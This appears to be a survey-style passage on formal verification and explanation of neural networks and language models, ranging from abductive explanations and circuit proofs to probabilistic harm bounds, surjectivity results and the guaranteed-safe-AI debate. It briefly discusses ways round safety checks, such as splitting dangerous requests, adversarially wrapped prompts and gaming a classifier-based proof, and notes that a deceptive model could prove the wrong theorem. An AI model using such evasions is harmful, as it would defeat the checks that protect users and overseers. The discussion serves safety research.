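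This is a claim of universal rejection, so one satisfiability call on the combined model described earlier can check it. Any accepted message that contains all of E′ refutes the explanation, so the certificate for a correct explanation is a proof that no such message exists. (Sälzer and colleagues write that finding an accepted message certifies the candidate set, but it does the opposite.)

Adding indicators to E′ keeps the guarantee, because every message that contains all of the larger set also contains all of the smaller one. We can therefore start with E and try dropping one indicator at a time. If the remaining set still guarantees rejection, we leave the indicator out. Otherwise, we put it back. One pass is enough, because an indicator we needed in a larger set is still needed in a smaller one. With n indicators, this takes n + 1 calls, including a first call to check E.

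For example, suppose the indicators a, b and c have weights 1, 1 and 2. The filter ignores repetitions and rejects a message if the weights of the indicators in it add up to at least 2. The full set passes the first check, and the other three calls depend on the order:

| Order | Set tested | Accepted message with all of these | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | {a, b} | none | drop c |
| | {b} | b | keep a |
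| | {a} | a | keep b |
| a, b, c | {b, c} | none | drop a |
| | {c} | none | drop b |
| | {} | the empty message | keep c |

The first order gives {a, b} and the second gives {c}. Neither set has a superfluous member, but {c} is smaller.

The algorithm also works with a sound verifier that sometimes returns no answer. If the verifier cannot prove that an indicator is unnecessary, the algorithm keeps it. The result still guarantees rejection but may be larger than it needs to be. If we test random messages instead of using a proof, the result may be too small to guarantee rejection.

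### Finding the smallest explanation

Dropping indicators one at a time can miss the smallest explanation, because the algorithm never reverses an earlier choice. Trying every set takes far too many calls. With 20 indicators, the one-pass algorithm needs 21 calls, but there are 184,756 sets of ten alone.

Witnesses can narrow the search. If the filter accepts a message, every correct explanation must contain at least one indicator that the message lacks. A second solver can then propose the smallest set that meets all the conditions found so far. In the example, the search goes as follows:

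1. The empty set fails because the filter accepts the empty message. An explanation must contain a, b or c.
2. The set {a} fails because the filter accepts a. An explanation must contain b or c.
3. The set {b} fails because the filter accepts b. An explanation must contain a or c.
4. The only single indicator that meets all three conditions is c, and no accepted message contains it.

Since every explanation must meet these conditions, none can be smaller than {c}. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) proposed using solvers to compute explanations for any model that can be written as constraints. The method can compute both explanations without superfluous members and explanations of the smallest size.

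How hard it is to find the smallest explanation depends on the model. Barceló and colleagues proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that it is easy for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. The method adds features in order of importance until they guarantee the decision. The example filter is a perceptron, and for it the method stops after picking c. For decision trees, deciding whether an explanation with at most k features exists is NP-complete.

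For ReLU networks with several layers, the same question is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains questions of the form "is there a small set such that every input has some property?", and most complexity theorists believe it is larger than NP. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that the worst-case complexity is the same when the other features may vary only by a limited amount.

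An explanation that only needs to contain no unnecessary features is easier to find. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) lists polynomial-time algorithms for linear classifiers, decision trees and decision graphs. For ReLU networks, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a procedure that drops one feature at a time and requires a verifier call at each step.

A contrastive explanation is the smallest change to the input that changes the decision. A single changed input certifies that the change works. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest change takes polynomial time for decision trees but is NP-hard for neural networks.

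Most of these results concern models with a fixed number of features and explain one decision at a time. The spam-filter explanation applies to all messages, so it is a global sufficient reason. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) notes that nobody has yet studied the complexity of such reasons systematically. Some answers follow from the results on satisfiability. If satisfiability is undecidable for a class of sequence models, no algorithm can check every proposed explanation for that class, since even checking the empty set requires deciding whether the model accepts anything. For diagonal SSMs with fixed precision, checking a set takes polynomial memory. An algorithm can try every set and reuse the memory, so finding the smallest explanation also takes only polynomial memory, although it may take far more time.

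### Explaining an automaton's decision

The same algorithm can explain a decision about a single word in terms of the word's positions. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) applies it to finite automata, which could include surrogates extracted from a network. An automaton is simple to run, but it can have thousands of states, and its path through them does not show which symbols mattered.

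One of their automata accepts the words that match one of these four patterns, where + means one or more copies of the letter before it:

- abcd+
- ab, then any letter from c to z, then e+
- bc+da
- bc+

It rejects accc. Suppose we fix some of the letters and let the others change, keeping the word's length the same. Fixing the first two letters, ac, guarantees rejection because every accepted word that starts with a continues with b. Fixing the first and last letters also guarantees it, because accepted four-letter words that start with a end in d or e. These are the only two explanations without superfluous letters. Counting how many of them include a position gives a measure of that position's importance. The first position is in both, the second and fourth are in one each, and the third is in neither.

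The explanation also depends on which changes are allowed. The automaton rejects ceccd, and the e in second place is enough to guarantee rejection for five-letter words. If longer strings may replace the other letters, the e is not enough, because the automaton accepts abeeee. The explanation then needs the pair ec, which no accepted word contains.

For a deterministic automaton with m states and a word of length n, finding one explanation takes time proportional to mn² times the size of the alphabet. If the language is given by a regular expression and strings of any length may replace the letters outside the explanation, finding even one is PSPACE-hard. Cuartas Granada and colleagues tried to find all explanations of each decision, mostly for automata with 10 to 2,500 states. Words had an average of 50 explanations, each with an average of 11 positions. The runs that finished within ten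 minutes took about 20 seconds on average, but many of the maze problems did not finish.

### Explanations computed for text classifiers

Exact explanations are much harder to compute for neural networks, and *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reported that the methods did not scale to them in practice. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021), La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues computed exact explanations for small networks that classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. These were fully connected or convolutional networks, not transformers or recurrent networks. They had at most about 20,000 parameters and represented each word by five numbers.

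La Malfa and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words that guarantees the classification when every other word's vector can vary within a limited region. They compared the hitting-set search described above with a branch-and-bound search. When each vector could vary by up to ε, they got these averages:

| ε | Words in explanation | Branch and bound | Hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 8 s | 64 s |
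| 0.05 | 5.5 | 176 s | 340 s |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 2,540 s | 3,563 s |

Running times varied greatly between texts. To speed up the hitting-set search, La Malfa and colleagues first ran quick attacks that change only a few words. A successful attack with few changes narrows the search, because the explanation must contain at least one of the changed words. With these attacks, the search finished in 79 seconds to 25 minutes on three texts where it had previously exceeded its two-hour limit. The longest inputs they explained had 100 words, and for these they used boxes around each word's nearest neighbours instead of balls.

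They also checked explanations from Anchors, a popular method that tests sampled variations of a text. For one network on film reviews, these explanations preserved the classification in 99.6 per cent of sampled variations on average, but only 12.5 per cent held throughout the boxes. For another network, none did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anchors, which does not guarantee that an explanation holds everywhere and samples real words, while the boxes also contain vectors that correspond to no word.

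The same method can show whether a classification depends on words that should not matter, such as names. It holds all other words fixed and checks whether changing the names can change the classification. If so, every explanation must include at least one name. In one film review, every explanation had to include the name "Derrida".

### Turning a circuit into formulas

Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour. A circuit is a selection of these parts, such as attention heads and the connections between them. To test a circuit, researchers usually set the rest of the network to zero or to typical values and check whether the circuit still gives the right answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes axioms, inspired by abstract interpretation, for what counts as a valid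 description of such a mechanism.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, turns claims about circuits into formulas for a solver. One task is to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark, depending on how it began. The formulas compare only the scores of these two tokens, so a proof does not rule out that the full model prefers some other token. Somani checks four claims:

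| Claim | What the solver looks for | Effect of a witness |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit follows a given rule | a prompt where the circuit and the rule disagree | refutes the claim |
| A connection is necessary | a prompt where removing the connection changes the answer | proves the claim |
| Irrelevant content has no effect | two prompts that differ only in such content but get different answers | refutes the claim |
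| The answer is robust | a small change to the last internal vector that alters the answer | refutes the claim |

Somani first verified all four claims for two circuits in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters. The circuit for closing quotations had three connections, and the one for closing brackets had six. Each task had only 128 inputs, so running the circuit on all of them is enough to check the first claim. But the robustness claim needs a proof, because it covers infinitely many vectors.

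For a model the size of GPT-2, Somani had to replace softmax with sparsemax, use a piecewise-linear activation function, and then remove layer normalisation by further training. These changes raised the model's loss on web text from 3.134 to 3.206, with removing normalisation accounting for only 0.009 of the increase. The products of queries and keys were still too hard for the solver, so Somani replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose positions by fixed rules about tokens and positions.

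Fixing the prompt also fixes the programs' choices, and exact fractions determine which linear piece of each activation function applies, so the circuit becomes a simple calculation. The final circuit had three connections, running from the token vectors to the first feed-forward layer, then to one program and then to the output. Somani verified all four claims on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. An earlier encoding took about 494 seconds to set up for a single prompt, so setting up all 1,280 would have taken about a week.

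The proof does not show that the original model works this way. When Somani disabled the two original heads, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it had another route to the answer. Training the whole model after installing the programs made this problem worse, because the model then gave correct answers even without the programs. Somani therefore trained only weights that have no effect when the programs are disabled, and froze the rest. This prevents training from creating a new route around the programs, but the original route remains.

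In the model without the programs, searches found no small circuit that was correct on every new prompt. A small circuit for closing brackets was correct on all 256 prompts used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A search using more prompts found one that was correct on 255 of 256 new prompts. The next bracket circuit was correct on all 512 new prompts, but it included all 144 attention heads. A quotation circuit with 17 connections was wrong on one of 512 new prompts.

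The solver also refuted a proposed rule that had fitted every example. On the input `! " !`, the rule gave a double quotation mark, but the network it was supposed to describe gave a single one. Somani reports a counterexample for the verified three-connection circuit outside the 1,280 prompts, so the circuit's proof cannot extend to all text.

### Why removing parts one at a time can fail

Removing one feature at a time works for abductive explanations because adding features never breaks the guarantee. Circuits do not always have this property. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example, simplified here, of a network with three parts. The first part outputs x₂ and the other two output x₁. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel out, so the network always outputs x₂.

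Removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with one part. The one-at-a-time algorithm never finds this circuit, because setting any single part to zero changes the result for some inputs, which makes every part seem necessary.

Hadad and colleagues avoid this by requiring the circuit to stay correct for every combination of values the removed parts can take. If a circuit passes this stricter test, adding parts cannot break it, so the one-at-a-time algorithm leaves no superfluous parts. In the example, the one-part circuit now fails because the removed copies could take the values 1 and 0, which would flip the result. The test therefore keeps parts that normally cancel out.

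They also measured how often circuits that pass tests on sampled inputs stay close to the network under small input changes. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran the network and the circuit side by side on image classification tasks:

| Images | Average size, sampled | Average size, proven | Sampled circuits that hold for all small changes | Average time for a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
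| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

The proven circuits were only slightly larger, but the sampled ones took less than a second to find. Hadad and colleagues did not test language models, and their method works only on networks the verifier can handle.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

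Somani's proof checks one prompt at a time, so its length grows with the number of prompts. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead use an understanding of the network to prove a claim about all inputs without running the network on each one.

They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one softmax attention head and no feed-forward network. For each model, they sought to prove a lower bound on the share of the 16,777,216 possible inputs that it gets right. The true share averaged 99.92 per cent.

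The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. For the input 10, 9, 9, 9, the 10 therefore gets about 53 per cent of the weight and the three 9s share the rest, so the models output 10. The order of the numbers has almost no effect.

A first shortcut uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 10 and the last is 7. If the model is correct on all such inputs whose remaining numbers are 3s or 10s, and on all those whose remaining numbers are 9s or 10s, it is also correct when a 3 and a 9 occur together. The proof therefore needs to consider only three different values at a time. Shorter proofs consider only two at a time and assume the worst about everything else. The average results over all models were:

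| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Three values at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Two values at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without the improvement below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with further approximations | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The third takes 16 times fewer operations than the second but loses another 25 points.

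Bounding related quantities separately gives loose results, as with interval arithmetic, so the improvement keeps them together. Gross and colleagues found which terms depend mainly on the same number and moved the shared part from one term to the other before bounding them. This doubled the proven accuracy without noticeably increasing the computation required.

The results suggest that a more accurate explanation gives a better bound. One type of proof assumes that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. The proven accuracy tended to be higher for models that fit this assumption more closely, even though their proofs were not longer.

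Small unexplained effects were the main obstacle. A simple pattern closely describes the product of several matrices that produces the attention scores. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound became far larger than the actual error and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that why such errors don't build up in a network often has no short explanation. This would be a serious problem for large models, which have many more layers.

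Later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) continues this approach. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade explanations. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. A vague explanation scores badly because it does not help prove anything.

### When a correct explanation is no help

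A formally correct explanation may still be too large to be useful. La Malfa and colleagues found that, when each word vector could vary by 0.1, the only explanation for a model's output on one ten-word film review was the whole review. A circuit for a bracket task is similarly uninformative if it includes every attention head.

An explanation can also be artificial because its guarantee covers inputs that never occur. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring the relationships between features can produce a huge number of redundant explanations. In the spam example, suppose b never occurs in real messages without c. Then {a, b} is still a formally correct explanation, but every real message it covers also contains c and is therefore already covered by {c}. Cooper and Amgoud's method compares the sets of inputs that explanations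 cover, so it can discard {a, b}.

Allowing fewer changes to the input also makes explanations shorter, but then they guarantee less. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* instead requires only that the decision stay the same with high probability. Designers can also build models that are easier to explain. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* proposes networks that output concise sufficient reasons themselves, and Somani's programs serve a similar purpose inside a transformer.

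Shortness is not enough either, since most of the Anchors explanations that La Malfa and colleagues checked were short but did not guarantee the classification. There is also little evidence about whether formal explanations help people. Cuartas Granada and colleagues tested how fast their method runs, not whether people find its explanations meaningful, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs gave no fundamentally new insights into the models. Counterexamples may be more useful in practice, because anyone can run the network on `! " !` and see that the proposed rule is wrong, while a proof that a circuit follows a rule may be unreadable.

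## What a proof would assure about a deployed language model

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful output. To make this claim of universal rejection precise enough for a verifier, the developer must define harmful output, fix the rule the model uses to generate text, and state which prompts the claim covers.

### Deciding which strings count as harmful

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, define harm by an oracle, a program that reads a complete response and always gives the same verdict on it. They took three oracles from existing safety benchmarks:

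| Harm | Condition for a violation |
|---|---|
| Leaked private data | The response contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt company's emails |
| Insecure code | The code matches a rule in a detector that combines text patterns with queries about syntax |
| Toxicity | Detoxify, a neural network, gives the response or any beginning of it a score of at least 0.5 |

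The list of addresses is exact but easy to get around, for example by writing "at" instead of @. The code rules must miss some cases or raise false alarms, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is secure. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen oracle. They point out that ordinary benchmarks rely on the same oracles.

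A second network can cover far more cases than a list, but the proof is then about that network's scores. Proving that a model never produces text that Detoxify scores at 0.5 or more shows that the model never produces toxic text only if Detoxify gives all toxic text such a score. That condition is another universal claim, about a set of texts that nobody can write down. Training the model until the proof succeeds makes this problem worse, because it removes the harmful responses that the classifier detects and may leave the ones it misses. The classifier can also give harmless text a high score, so a solver looking for a witness may return a meaningless string.

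Whether a response is harmful can depend on the prompt. For example, "Yes" is harmful if the prompt asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and they are not. To rule out such cases, the specification has to cover pairs of prompts and responses, and in this example it would need the correct medical answers. An attacker can also split a dangerous request into several that look innocent, so that no single response violates the specification.

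### When every string is possible

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a model that samples its tokens can produce any string up to the length limit in response to any prompt (except where probabilities round to zero). Claiming that the model cannot produce a particular string would therefore be false. A useful claim has to specify a decoding rule or limit the string's probability.

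Take a model with three tokens: a harmless word a, a harmful word x, and an end marker. For some prompt, it chooses its tokens with these probabilities:

| Position | a | x | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Every later token | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

A response is harmful if it contains x. Let h be the probability that x appears after an initial a. The next token is x with probability 0.06, or another a with probability 0.40, in which case the probability that x appears later is again h. So h = 0.06 + 0.40h, which gives h = 0.1. The probability of a harmful response is therefore 0.02 + 0.80 · 0.1 = 0.10.

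The decoding rule can change this result completely. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to total at least p. A temperature of ½ squares all probabilities and rescales them.

| Decoding rule | Probability of a harmful response |
|---|---|
| Full sampling | 10% |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | 8.2% |
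| Temperature ½ | 1.2% |
| Top-p with p = 0.90 | 0 |
| Greedy | 0 |

A proof for greedy decoding does not cover the same model sampled at temperature 1, and anyone who downloads the weights can choose the temperature.

Greedy decoding makes the response a function of the prompt, so the question is again one of ordinary reachability. But each generated token takes another pass through the network, so verifying a 32-token response requires unrolling the model 32 times. Without a length limit, the question is undecidable because models that generate tokens are Turing-complete.

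If the model samples its responses, the claim becomes "for every permitted prompt, the probability of a harmful response is at most p". The acceptable p depends on how often people can try. At 10 per cent per response, someone who asks ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful response. At one in a million, a service that gives a billion responses a day could still produce about a thousand harmful ones.

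### Bounding the probability for one prompt

BEAVER computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a single prompt. It builds a tree of possible responses and always extends the most probable unresolved one. Each extension takes one run of the model, which gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The total probability of the harmful responses found so far is a lower bound on the probability of harm. Adding the probability of all unresolved responses gives an upper bound.

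In the example, any beginning that contains x is already harmful, so the method doesn't need to extend it. The bounds develop as follows:

| Runs of the model | Harmless | Harmful | Unresolved | Bounds on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.020 | 0.800 | 2.0% to 82.0% |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.068 | 0.320 | 6.8% to 38.8% |
| 3 | 0.785 | 0.087 | 0.128 | 8.7% to 21.5% |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 9.5% to 14.6% |

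If the developer tolerates at most 5 per cent, two runs prove that the model fails. If the limit is 15 per cent, four runs prove that it passes. If the limit is exactly 10 per cent, the bounds keep tightening but never prove either result.

Wadhwa and colleagues applied the method to five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far larger than the transformers that the methods in earlier sections certified. The method can handle models of this size because the prompt is fixed. The verifier only has to run the network, rather than bound its behaviour over a set of inputs.

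For each task, they wrapped ordinary benchmark requests in adversarial instructions to get 300 prompts, and limited responses to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was above 10 per cent, and safe otherwise. The numbers of prompts that the method proved risky, proved safe or left open were:

| Model | Insecure code: risky, safe, open | Toxicity: risky, safe, open |
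|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103, 54, 143 | 54, 142, 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117, 59, 124 | 281, 1, 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120, 19, 161 | 262, 0, 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97, 57, 146 | 93, 74, 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155, 25, 120 | 279, 1, 20 |

The method took about two minutes per prompt. On toxicity, it proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a verifier based on sampling. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the sampling verifier adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses it samples and ignores how often violations occur. Its budget allowed at least 78 responses per prompt. If 60 of them were toxic, then by ordinary statistics the true rate is almost certainly above 10 per cent.

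Guaranteed bounds are more useful where statistics are weak, as with rare violations, but in those cases the method takes too long. On the toxicity task, it left an average of 22 per cent of the probability unresolved for Qwen3-4B. Proving that harm occurs less than once in a million responses would require resolving all but a millionth of the probability, and the number of likely beginnings grows rapidly with the length of the response. An earlier method by Nazeri and colleagues gives only a lower bound on harm, so it can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

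To cover more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues randomly sampled prompts from a large adversarial set and verified each one. For each model, at least 42 per cent of the prompts in the set for email addresses are risky, with 95 per cent confidence. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all tasks, but the lower bound for toxicity is only 14 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Because these bounds come from sampling a chosen source of prompts, they have the limits described earlier for random testing.

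They also tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the oracle, the final answer was still provably risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other. The answer therefore needs to be checked even when the code in the reasoning has passed.

### Whether some internal input produces every output

A proof for all prompts must cover sets of inputs, and verifiers usually replace tokens with ranges of vectors. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) studies the case where the input can be any vector. A function is surjective if every output comes from some input. An architecture is almost always surjective if some input produces the given output for all weights and outputs except a set of zero volume.

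Most modern transformers apply layer normalisation before each attention or feed-forward step f, and then add the result to the original vector:

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Jiang and Haghtalab prove that g is surjective for every continuous f. The normalised vector has limited length, so f can change x only by a limited amount. Suppose x is a single number, the normalisation is any bounded function, and the change always lies between −5 and 5. Then g(5) is at most 10 and g(15) is at least 10. Since g is continuous, it equals 10 for some x from 5 to 15.

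For vectors, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous function from a ball to itself leaves at least one point in place. If M is the largest possible change, the function that sends x to y − f(LN(x)) maps a ball of radius slightly more than M plus the length of y into itself. It therefore leaves some point x in place, so x = y − f(LN(x)) and g(x) = y. A chain of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends to a whole stack of transformer layers. The proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so safety training cannot remove all the inputs that produce a given y.

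Whether a layer is almost always surjective depends on its form. Softmax attention without the residual connection and normalisation is not, and neither is a ReLU network with one hidden layer. For example, if all the weights leading to one output of the ReLU network are positive, that output can never fall below its bias. Retention, a simpler form of attention without softmax, is almost always surjective.

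These theorems do not show that every output can be produced by some prompt. Prompts correspond to isolated points in a continuous space, and the input in the theorem need not be one of them. The outputs are also vectors that the network computes at all positions at once, whereas a chatbot feeds each token back in before it computes the next. For a simplified version of this process, in which the model reads its own output vector as the next input, Jiang and Haghtalab prove that the model cannot produce every pair of successive outputs, because the second output always equals the first plus a change of limited size.

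Given suitable internal inputs, GPT-2's last layer decodes to a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published in 2025, years after the model was trained. A model's ability to output a text when its internal inputs are chosen this way is therefore not evidence that it memorised the text.

A verification method therefore has to restrict the input vectors it considers to regions near real tokens. If it allows every vector, almost every unwanted output vector will have some input that produces it, and the proof must fail. The theorems apply more directly to networks with continuous inputs. In one common robot controller design, almost every sequence of actions follows from some sequence of observations, although a real camera may be unable to deliver the required values.

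Jiang and Haghtalab take their results as further evidence that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence. This evidence is weak for text models because the theorems don't concern prompts. Jiang and Haghtalab also acknowledge that an input may exist even if no one can find it, and that an attacker aiming for an exact text must already know that text.

### Claims within reach

Much narrower claims are provable today, even for the largest models, because the proof can be about a small program around the network. In constrained decoding, for example, a monitor checks before each token which continuations can still lead to a permitted string, and the decoder blocks all others. *ChopChop* (2025) calls this method sound if every string it returns meets the constraint, and complete if it can return every string that meets the constraint.

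The automaton described earlier is enough to enforce the rule that every key k must be followed immediately by a value v. In the state "expecting", the decoder permits v and blocks everything else, including the end marker. If the output has a length limit, the decoder must also block k at the last position. Every finished output is then well-formed regardless of the network's weights, so the proof has to cover only a few lines of code.

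Blocking x in the three-token example works the same way and reduces the probability of harm from 10 per cent to zero. But this guarantee covers only the form of the output, so a well-formed message can still contain dangerous instructions, and a model that cannot write a forbidden word can still paraphrase it.

Blocking tokens one at a time can also distort the model's output, since a token may be permitted now but make the constraint hard to meet later. To avoid this, the decoder needs the probability that the finished text will meet the constraint. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) estimates this probability with a hidden Markov model, a simple generator that moves at random between hidden states. With high probability, every estimate is within a chosen percentage of the true value for the hidden Markov model, but the theorem does not cover how closely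 that model matches the language model.

Small components are also realistic targets:

| Claim | What the proof must analyse | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every output follows a given format | the decoder | whether the content is true or harmful |
| The filter rejects every message that contains a listed phrase | a small filter network | paraphrases |
| An agent runs only commands from an approved list | the program that runs the commands | harmful uses of approved commands |

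The last claim restricts what can happen as a result of the model's output, rather than the output itself, and it would hold even if an attacker completely controlled that output.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this idea to AI systems that act in the world. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. For a system that balances a power grid, the verifier might prove that the chance of a blackout stays below some limit for every demand pattern in the model.

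This avoids having to list harmful strings, because harm is defined as an effect in the model. The proof also doesn't have to analyze the network's internals if a verified gatekeeper checks each proposed action. Besides verifiers that produce formal proofs, the framework accepts procedures that compute a bound on the probability of harm with a known rate of convergence.

Advocates give two main reasons for such a high standard. The first is that society already demands strict evidence of safety for critical infrastructure, and some AI systems may soon be at least as critical. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of proof above certain levels of risk or capability. The second reason is that only a proof can rule out every attack available to a specified class of adversaries.

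In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof that relies on a world model still leaves someone to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on analysing threats directly. The objection is strongest for the harms people fear most from a general chatbot. Engineers have equations for a power grid, but nobody has a model of how a persuasive message affects millions of readers or whether a biology answer helps someone make a weapon.

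Andrew Dickson writes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades. Dickson recommends extreme scepticism towards claims that verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. The transformers certified so far are small, which supports this scepticism.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) also raise an objection in principle. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, they define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, as trusted if people assume that it is safe, and as generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human capability. They prove that no system can have all three properties. But the definitions are very strict, so the result does not apply to a system for a narrow task or one that may fail with some small probability.

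One advocate of formal verification replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that past experience is a poor guide, because adversaries will become much more powerful and AI will become much better at mathematics. The advocate also argued that we should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified. This is a good answer to the undecidability theorems, since a designer can choose a system that comes with a proof. It is a weaker answer to the objection about world models, because better mathematics makes proofs easier to produce, but whether a model matches the world is an empirical question.

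The largest test of these ideas so far is the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British research funding agency. Its aim in 2024 was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme then cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose, because general models were gaining the necessary skills faster than expected.

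*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, reports that the £18 million set aside for this work went to verification tools instead. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes £22 million for eight new projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use.

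ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to politics, not to the critics' arguments. Still, those arguments are weaker against the new targets, because a computer program, unlike a model of human society, has an exact mathematical description.

### Proofs about the software a model writes

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem had Anthropic's model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover the compiled code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. They total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

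According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems concern 239 small test programs that call the libraries. Each program ends normally on every input below 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. That covers more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs, whereas no verifier can yet check a large language model on every ten-token prompt.

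Code is easier to verify than trained weights, partly because programmers design it around conditions that make it work. If a loop reads a file one byte at a time, the programmer made sure the position never exceeds the file's length, and a proof can use this condition as an invariant. Trained weights come with no such conditions, and small unexplained effects were the main obstacle for Gross and colleagues.

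The specification, "does not crash", is also short, nearly the same for every program, and needs no definition of harm. It leaves out a great deal, including whether a library computes the right answers. The theorems cover only these test programs, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers the complete run of an x86 program under Linux. Leip believes it is the first such proof to be published.

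People can trust these proofs without trusting Claude, because a separate program checks every step. A model that makes mistakes, or even tries to deceive, can't get a false theorem past a correct checker, but it can still prove the wrong theorem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a developer who had Claude formalise a software package and got 16 sets of corrections from a few short prompts. They call the result good news, but stress that a checked proof covers only its own formal model and specification. Now that proofs take little effort to produce, progress is limited mainly by choosing the right model and specification. Ammann likewise expects trust to depend mostly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

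As a practical substitute for proving that a language model never writes dangerous code, its users can refuse to run any code that lacks a checked proof of the properties they care about. This method does not help with medical advice or persuasion, where the text itself does the harm.

### What rules and standards ask for

Some technical standards provide for formal verification. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, allows proofs to replace certain tests. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but does not require formal proofs.

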